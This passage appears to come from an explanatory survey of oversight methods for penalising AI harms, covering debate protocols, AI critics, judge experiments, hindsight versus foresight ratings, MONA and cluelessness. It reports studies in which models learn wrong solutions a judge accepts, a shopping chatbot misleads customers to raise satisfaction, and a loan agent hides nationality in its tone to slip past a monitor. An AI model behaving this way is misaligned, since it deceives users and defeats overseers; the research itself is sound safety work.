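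Honest debaters with delicate arguments are at a disadvantage, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·δ. In their example, two thirds of studies find a drug effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has ρ = 4, because many studies would have to be wrong to overturn it.

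With d rounds of splitting, their theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answers and has a stable argument, she can expect a payoff of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply, needing only moderately more computation than hers, that keeps her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η (eta) is a small number that Bob can reduce by computing more. An Alice who often answers wrongly therefore earns less than an honest one. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of the co-authors found and corrected. The proof in the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

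Stability also affects how many debates training needs. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, with q subclaims per round, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in q^d debates. In the new protocol, a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With q = 4, ρ = 2 and d = 5, that is roughly 32 debates instead of 1,024. But the limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for q = 4 and about a billion for q = 10, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

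Safety claims may be among those less suited to the protocol. "This plan harms nobody" is true only if the plan spares the groundwater, the air, the workers and so on. When a conclusion needs all q subclaims, ρ equals q and the saving disappears. Alice can do better by offering several tests of each point, so that no single result is decisive. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. For a penalty, this mistake is safer than accepting a false claim, but it would still block harmless plans whose safety depends on one precise calculation.

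### How much AI critics help

In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in computer code. It caught more deliberately planted bugs than paid human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. People working with it made fewer of these false reports than CriticGPT alone and caught a similar number of bugs.

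Planted bugs have the same limitation as other tests with known answers, because nobody can plant a harm that nobody has thought of.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites an earlier finding that larger models write better critiques but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Progress in AI could therefore help or hurt the judge. The paper also notes that debate has worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the same text, so some of the early gains came from debaters supplying missing facts rather than from the judge reasoning better.

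In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a critic of equal ability agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker model, given the full output of both, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the solver's output. The researchers measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising wrong ones. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, depending on the models and the instructions, and made no clear difference for the other two.

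In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A penalty learned from human judgement requires this kind of improvement, which means catching more harm without raising more false alarms. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from later rounds of rebuttal.

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters, and five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The second condition looks harder to meet when people judge plans for the real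 world, because a judge can run a program on the input that a critic says will break it, but someone reviewing a plan for a factory cannot easily rerun a soil test.

Most studies use debate on finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used it during training, when a model has time to learn the judge's weaknesses. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The same model learned to write solutions and to criticise them. Apart from penalties for things such as length, the solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that went to the solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

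Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Holding accuracy near its peak may matter more than the extra two points, since developers without an answer key cannot tell when training has begun to lower accuracy.

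These gains depended on limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A penalty trained on such verdicts would block nearly everything. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also has a drawback, because some real flaws take more than 150 words to explain.

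### Debates with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They ran five experiments with 507 participants and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general view of the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison, called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement and answered the participant's questions.

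| Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but consultancy did not. The debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy, so part of its improvement may be a return to the average, although it also finished ahead of the consultancy group. The vote was the most accurate, presumably because people who had understood the debate were more confident. Individual judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time.

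Even so, individual judges were wrong after more than 40% of debates, although the questions had known answers and one debater was always assigned to defend the correct one. In the solvent case, nobody has identified the truth, so nobody can assign a debater to defend it. The consultant had to argue for the false statement half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. The experiment therefore shows that debate is better than listening to an advocate whose side is chosen by a coin toss, but it does not compare debate with asking a good AI for its own answer.

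AI judges did worse than people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. This matters for penalties because developers can afford human judges for only a small sample of debates and would probably leave the rest to AI.

Rhetoric that exploits cognitive biases can also sway people judging a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, by giving its early claims undue prominence, adding logical fallacies, using jargon or making the speeches longer. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6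 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), and it could help either the true accusation or the false one.

The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But training would also select speeches that sway the judge, and far more thoroughly. If both debaters learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. The researchers did not test this, because they manipulated only one side at a time.

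### Judges who defer to the AI

In an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that even simple help works. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts and suggested another explanation, that participants could answer the questions they knew and accept the model's answers to the rest.

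Suppose each question has two options. A person knows the answer to a share k of them and guesses the others, while the model is right with probability a on the questions the person does not know. The scores are then

Person alone = k + (1 − k)/2

Person with model = k + (1 − k)·a

With k = 0.3 and a = 0.75, the person scores 65% alone and 82.5% with the model. If the model is right on 75% of all questions, the pair also outscores the model alone, even though the person never caught a mistake by examining its arguments. The pair's advantage over the model comes entirely from things the person knew and the model got wrong, so it shrinks as models improve. For invisible harms, k is zero, so the rating is whatever the model suggests.

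The evidence comes from conversations about a test of factual knowledge. Participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and those who had sent none did best. If cross-examining the model explained their success, longer conversations should have helped. This is only suggestive, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in a second task, where participants had five minutes to answer questions about a long story and seldom knew the answer beforehand.

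Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, but people using it were right only 69%. A second group also read arguments the model had written for both options and was right 73% of the time, which was not clearly different from the model's score.

The main experiment gave 106 people much more time. Each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%.

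Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, although less so than in its right ones. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the errors. A reviewer who looked up the new solvent could be misled in the same way, because a search would find its approved uses but nothing about the breakdown product that nobody had tested for.

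Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple forms of help, not a full debate. They know of no published experiment in which human judges using any of these methods did better than people who simply received a leading AI's answer and reasons. Carro and colleagues' later study is not such an experiment, because its consultant argued for assigned answers.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict because of a mistaken objection. Most studies record only whether the judge accepted or rejected an answer. The same group's *FindTheFlaws* (2026) contains solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Many have expert notes on where they go wrong, so researchers can check whether a judge found the real flaw. If a critic persuades reviewers to reject the solvent because its safety data sheet is too short, a penalty model trained on their verdicts will learn to block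 short data sheets.

### When judges are wrong about the final question

Debate reduces a large question to a small one, but people can be wrong about small questions too. In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Geoffrey Irving considers what to do if these errors are systematic. He assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

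Irving's proposal gives one debater the power to overrule the judge. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob chooses a rule R, which marks some questions with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Whenever the debate asks a person a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any other. He may mark only a limited share of questions:

P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

If people are wrong in at most a share ε of their answers, Bob can correct all their errors. He can also overrule correct answers, so if both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument holds up against errors in any share ε of the answers. Suppose people wrongly believe the solvent's breakdown product is harmless. Bob can overrule them, and Alice then needs another reason to call the plan safe, such as evidence that the factory burns all its waste solvent and none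 reaches the soil.

A complete list of the questions Bob would overrule would be impossibly long. Irving instead suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, resetting it every time so that it cannot adapt its answers as the debate unfolds. Developers could test the copy on sample questions to check that it does not overrule too many. The copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving is unsure how to avoid this.

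The proposal also depends on whether μ covers the questions people ordinarily get or the ones trained debaters end up putting to them, which may be very different. Suppose people answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly but are always wrong about how new compounds behave in soil, the subject of 0.5% of ordinary questions. If debaters learn to steer every argument towards that subject, people will be wrong nearly every time.

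Neither choice of μ fully solves this problem. If Bob's limit of 1% applies to ordinary questions, he can overrule every answer about soil chemistry, so Alice cannot use that subject even when she is right. If the limit applies to the questions that debates produce, Bob can overrule only one in a hundred of them, even though people get almost all of them wrong. Developers can see which questions debates produce, but they still have to assume how often people get them wrong.

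Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the post, asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Dai also doubted that many true claims would survive Bob's power to overrule the judge. If the human judge were replaced with an infallible oracle that can tell whether any program will eventually stop, Bob could overrule it on every question relevant to one program, because those questions are a tiny share of all possible questions. Alice could then win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle.

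Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by putting in more effort, for example by giving a team of experts extra time. Comparing these answers with the usual ones would give developers some idea of ε, if they also knew μ. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful tasks, then lower it slightly. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing", but expected developers to set many safety parameters this way.

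Both answers are practical, but they miss the errors that matter most. A team of experts in 1930 would have agreed with everyone else about CFCs, so comparing their judgements with other people's would have shown no error. Raising ε as far as possible shows how much doubt a system can tolerate and still be useful, but people's real error rate could be higher than that.

Developers could also choose more varied judges, who are less likely to make the same errors. Carro and colleagues tried this with panels of seven AI judges that discussed each debate. Panels of different models with different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Variety can help only when at least one judge has the missing knowledge or can recognise the better argument.

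### Evidence that shares a weakness

Breaking a question into parts also creates the problem of combining the answers. Bowkis and colleagues, who warned that training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, argue that current oversight methods do not solve this problem.

Suppose ten studies all find the solvent safe, and each had a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten would miss it would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten tested only the solvent itself, and there is a 5% chance that the danger lies in its breakdown product, the chance that all ten would miss it is at least 5%. Every study may be accurate about what it tested, and a judge may assess each one correctly, but a judge who treats their errors as independent would still be far too confident that the solvent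 is safe.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers in which AI agents find that a new AI is trustworthy, although all ten depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Debate usually breaks a claim into steps that follow logically from one another, whereas a safety assessment must combine many uncertain pieces of evidence whose errors are related in ways nobody fully knows. Bowkis and colleagues therefore consider existing methods unsuitable for judging such assessments.

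Prover-estimator debate may be part of the answer. The estimator, Bob, gives a joint probability for the subclaims at each step, so he can express the belief that several would fail together. But he can do this only for the few subclaims in that step, and only if he knows or suspects that they share a weakness.

Bowkis and colleagues also point out that some of the smaller questions will still be hard to judge, such as how relevant a laboratory result is to conditions outside the laboratory. Splitting up a question remains useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers consider it an open question how often this is true. They suggest testing methods on problems that specialists can judge and others cannot, including problems with related pieces of evidence.

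### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a computer can replace the human judge at the last step. Lean is a programming language in which people or AIs can write a proof so precisely that a small program can check every line. Jargon, length and confident wording don't affect the result, and nobody has to understand the proof. An obfuscated argument fails because the program checks every step, not just a sample. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could be required to prove their mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. This would suit both kinds of argument well, because a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, which makes it unstable in their sense.

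Machine checking could catch some harms that human reviewers regularly miss. If developers can state exactly what a program must never do, such as send a password to another computer, they can require an AI to supply a proof that its code never does it. A reviewer might overlook the few characters that open a security hole, but a proof checker would reject the proof.

Somebody must first state the property, however, and they may leave out harms they don't know about. For the factory, the requirement might be that the concentration of every chemical on a regulator's list stays below its legal limit. An AI could correctly prove this from a model of the factory and the surrounding soil. But if the breakdown product is not on the list, or the model leaves out the reaction that produces it, the groundwater will still be contaminated. A broader requirement, such as "the plan harms nobody", would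 cover the contamination, but nobody knows how to write it in a form that a computer can check.

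## Would judging outcomes later reveal long-run harms?

People who cannot predict a harm may still recognise it after it has happened. A reviewer who knows nothing about soil chemistry might approve the new solvent today and condemn it in ten years, when the town's wells are contaminated. Developers could therefore ask people to rate what a plan did, instead of what they expect it to do, and train the penalty model on those later ratings.

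Ratings of a plan's expected effects are foresight ratings, and ratings that people give after seeing the effects are hindsight ratings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the difference mathematically. Slightly simplified, the two ratings are

Foresight = Σ b(s | y)·U(s, a)

Hindsight = Σ w(s)·U(s, a)

Here y is what the AI tells a person, a is what the person then does, and U(s, a) is how well that action turns out if the facts are s. In a foresight rating, the probabilities b(s | y) are the person's beliefs after hearing the AI. In a hindsight rating, the probabilities w(s) come from a world model, which predicts what will happen. An AI can raise its foresight rating by making people too optimistic, but it can raise its hindsight rating only by changing what they do.

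### A shopping adviser and its simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised customers in an online shop. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see a table of the products' features, but the customer had to ask the chatbot about them.

In training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two shops had given better service. A reward model learned from these preferences, and the chatbot learned to maximise the reward. This method is very close to the kind of penalty at issue, except that it uses a reward. The simulation seems to have been accurate. When 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, the majority always preferred the same shop as the simulated customer, whose purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten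 scenarios are few, but they suggest that the prediction gap was small and that the judgement gap caused most of the harm.

The researchers measured how well each customer really did:

- A customer who bought nothing scored 0.
- A customer whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1.
- Any other customer scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a customer who buys it scores 1, and a customer who pays $1,860 for another 8K model scores 0.77.

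As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell below zero. To repair this, Liang and colleagues had a world model simulate whether the purchase met the requirement, and showed the customer the result before asking for a preference. The final figures for a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B were:

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
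| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own, weaker model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K, although its table listed no resolution for that model. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes correctly recommended the one at $1,438.

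The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots based on a newer model, Llama-3-8B. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
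| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In one study, people could not tell the better adviser from the worse one until they saw what they had bought. The purchases were imaginary and the study took about five minutes, so it provides no evidence about harms that take years to appear.

Training with simulated outcomes also failed to stop a chatbot from leaving out a cheaper option. A customer wanted an affordable dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the chatbot mentioned only a $950 model, although another suitable one cost $770. The customer would find that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. People can't tell what they missed from how one choice turned out, unless they also see the alternatives.

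### What a simulated outcome takes for granted

The weaker world model made more mistakes but still helped, because the chatbot could not exploit those mistakes through what it told the customer. Suppose a simulation is wrong about a television's resolution 20% of the time, at random. Honest advice then satisfies the customer in 80% of simulations, while a lie about the resolution does so in only 20%. With immediate ratings, the lie would please every customer who believed it. This protection works only if developers keep the chatbot's claims out of the information the world model uses.

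An AI that chooses plans can also benefit from the world model's mistakes by selecting a plan whose harm the simulation leaves out, even though it cannot change the simulation's results by persuasion. If the world model contains nothing about how the solvent breaks down in soil, every simulated future will have clean wells, however many are run. The shop experiment avoided this problem because all the relevant facts were in a table, and the only harm was a missing feature that the customer had asked for.

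The simulation also has to show the harm in a form that the rater can recognise. Most reviewers would make little of a forecast of 40 micrograms of some compound per litre of water, but they would see the harm in a forecast of extra cancer cases. In the shop, the rater was also the person affected. Reviewers of the factory's plan may live elsewhere, so the simulation would have to show them what happens to the people downstream. A world model that predicted the contamination but showed reviewers only what they expected to see would fail in the same way as a dishonest reporter.

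### The case for rating plans in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, recommend nearly the opposite. They worry that an agent rewarded for outcomes will learn to produce outcomes that look good through a series of steps that nobody understands. Their method instead rewards each step separately, adding an overseer's forecast of the step's later usefulness to any immediate reward. What happens afterwards doesn't change that reward, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a trick that would only work later.

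In one of their experiments, an agent rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. Agents trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

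Farquhar and colleagues then replaced the forecast with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the decision-maker read the rewritten application, and the first step earned approval if the copy decided "correctly". The agent went back to conveying nationality through tone. The researchers cite this result as a specific danger of Liang and colleagues' method, and they prefer to combine foresight ratings with scalable oversight.

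The trick returned because the faulty outcome measure rewarded decisions that matched biased data. Simulated outcomes are safer when raters can see everything that matters about the result, as they nearly could in the shop. But if the outcome doesn't show a harm, the AI has a reason to look for plans that hide it.

Foresight ratings can miss harms that the overseer doesn't recognise in advance, which is the problem hindsight was meant to fix. MONA's approval depends on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and the solvent does seem good. The method would also reject some excellent plans, as would a rule that blocks plans people cannot understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder.

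### When mistakes are small enough to correct

Developers could also wait for real outcomes, which do not depend on a world model. This is reasonable if they can correct mistakes before much damage is done. In 2021, Christiano described such a situation as "low-stakes", meaning that no small number of the AI's decisions matters much. Let ρ (rho) be the most that one bad decision can cost, and k the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can retrain it on the results of the first. Over T decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, within a constant multiple of

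ρ·k·√T

The average loss per decision then falls as T grows. Suppose the constant is 1, a bad decision costs at most $100, and retraining takes 50 decisions. The total loss is at most $500,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $50 per decision, and at most $5 million over a million decisions, or $5 per decision.

An AI in a low-stakes setting can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem badly at first and improve with retraining. But retraining corrects only the mistakes that somebody notices. Christiano acknowledged that the best decision may depend on facts about which people get no feedback for years. He also warned that things could still go badly wrong even if every change had to happen in thousands of small steps, because people might understand none of them.

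For harms that take time to recognise, k should therefore include all the decisions the AI makes before anyone sees the problem. Over a delay of 44 years, as with CFCs, an AI making one decision a day would make about 16,000 decisions.

Buhl and colleagues' safety argument for debate relies on the low-stakes condition, which they write probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They think some highly consequential uses of AI might still meet it. For other uses, they suggest correcting the AI on candidate actions before it carries any out, which again depends on foresight.

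### Harm that cannot be undone

Learning from outcomes fails most clearly when a single mistake is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too costly. Its usual goal is to make the average loss per decision approach zero, which permits any number of costly mistakes along the way. They instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step:

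P(no catastrophe) = μ₁·μ₂·…·μ_T

If every decision is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe is only 37%. Hindsight ratings would give little warning, because about 999 out of 1,000 such decisions turn out well. As Plaut and colleagues observe, people see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was.

Their solution is for the agent to ask a mentor what to do. They prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They get a much better result by assuming that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and that an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The share of decisions on which the agent must ask for help then approaches zero as the number of decisions grows, and so does its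 total extra risk compared with the mentor. The agent acts alone only when a situation closely resembles one it has already asked about. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this method.

Both conditions are hard to meet, and the guarantee is only that the agent will avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, who may not know about the solvent's breakdown product.

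### Harm that comes late or has many causes

Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ratings as people see further into the future. If raters see N steps, what happens afterwards can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1)·(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and γ (gamma) is how much each step counts relative to the one before. The unseen part is thus at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest difference possible.

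Suppose each step is a year and γ is 0.97. Ten years of hindsight could leave out 72% of that difference, and raters would need to see 151 years of outcomes to bring the omitted share below 1%. With γ at 0.9, 43 years would be enough, but only because a harm 44 years away would count for about 1% as much as the same harm today. The proof also assumes that raters' mistakes are random, so it does not cover a harm that they see but fail to recognise.

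People can also observe a harm without being able to connect it with the plan. Suppose a town normally has about 100 cases of a certain cancer a year, and the solvent adds five. Chance alone makes the yearly number vary by about ten, so nobody would notice the increase. Over 16 years the solvent would add 80 cases, while chance would typically shift the total by about 40. That would be suggestive, but other factories, changes in smoking and better diagnosis could also explain the increase. In a simulation, developers can isolate the solvent's effect by comparing runs with and without it, provided that the simulation includes the chemistry.

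*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found a subtler effect by comparing groups of people. AI that sought a relationship with its users made them feel 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment than AI that avoided one. This benefit faded over repeated sessions, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve users' psychological or social health. People who had emotional conversations with the AI had somewhat worse emotional wellbeing afterwards than others, which the researchers interpret as a possible missed opportunity rather than direct harm. A single user looking back could hardly have detected this, because they would not know how they would have felt otherwise.

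Sometimes the plan also changes the person who later judges it. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which Claude's users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Some lost money, damaged relationships or faced legal trouble, yet afterwards most still expressed the false beliefs rather than regret. Outside reviewers would therefore probably judge such outcomes better than the users would.

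### Harms that nobody can foresee

If the AI can foresee a harm that people cannot, a faithful simulation of the future lets people condemn the plan before anyone carries it out. If neither the AI nor anyone else can foresee the harm, the simulation will leave it out, so judging the simulation cannot replace waiting for the real outcome.

Philosophers call an extreme version of this ignorance "cluelessness". James Lenman argued in 2000 that people know so little about the distant effects of their actions that consequences can give them hardly any moral guidance. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across a road. The short delay changes when other people travel and meet, and eventually which children they conceive. Everything those children do counts among the effects, so the good or harm that follows will almost certainly outweigh the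 help.

Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance need not affect the decision. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either more likely to do so. The possibility adds the same expected harm to both options. It would also add the same amount to the penalty for every plan, so the AI's choice would not change. If historians later traced a dictator back to one plan, people would rate that plan as harmful in hindsight, but the rating would not help the penalty model assess the next plan.

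Greaves is more troubled by cases with serious reasons on each side. Distributing bednets against malaria saves children's lives, which also affects the size of the population. The effects of this could be larger than the direct benefit, and there are reasonable arguments both that they would be good and that they would be bad. Treating the two as equally likely would be arbitrary. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects Greaves's distinction between these cases and the simpler ones, and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

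A penalty model trained on people's ratings would still give the bednets a single number, which would not show how little evidence supported it. Greaves considers using a range of probabilities instead. If the reasonable estimates of a plan's chance of serious harm ran from 0.1 to 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 would not settle whether to block it. A lenient rule would block a plan only if some alternative was better on every estimate. A strict rule would block a plan if any alternative was better on even one estimate, and so might block every plan.

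CFCs fall between these examples. Nobody foresaw the damage they did, but it did not depend on chance events, because every release contributed to it. Once chemists understood the mechanism, they could apply that knowledge to other long-lived compounds containing chlorine. People can therefore learn about harms of this kind from real outcomes, although no penalty based on predicted ratings could have singled out CFCs beforehand.

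General habits may reduce such harms before anyone knows what they are. *clues for consequentialists* replies to Lenman that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if nobody can trace the distant effects of a particular act. A company with a hundred factories, for example, might make a habit of trying each new solvent at one site first and monitoring the groundwater there for everything it can measure. If the breakdown product appeared during the trial, one town's water would already be contaminated, but reviewers would know about the danger before they rated the plans for the other 99 sites.
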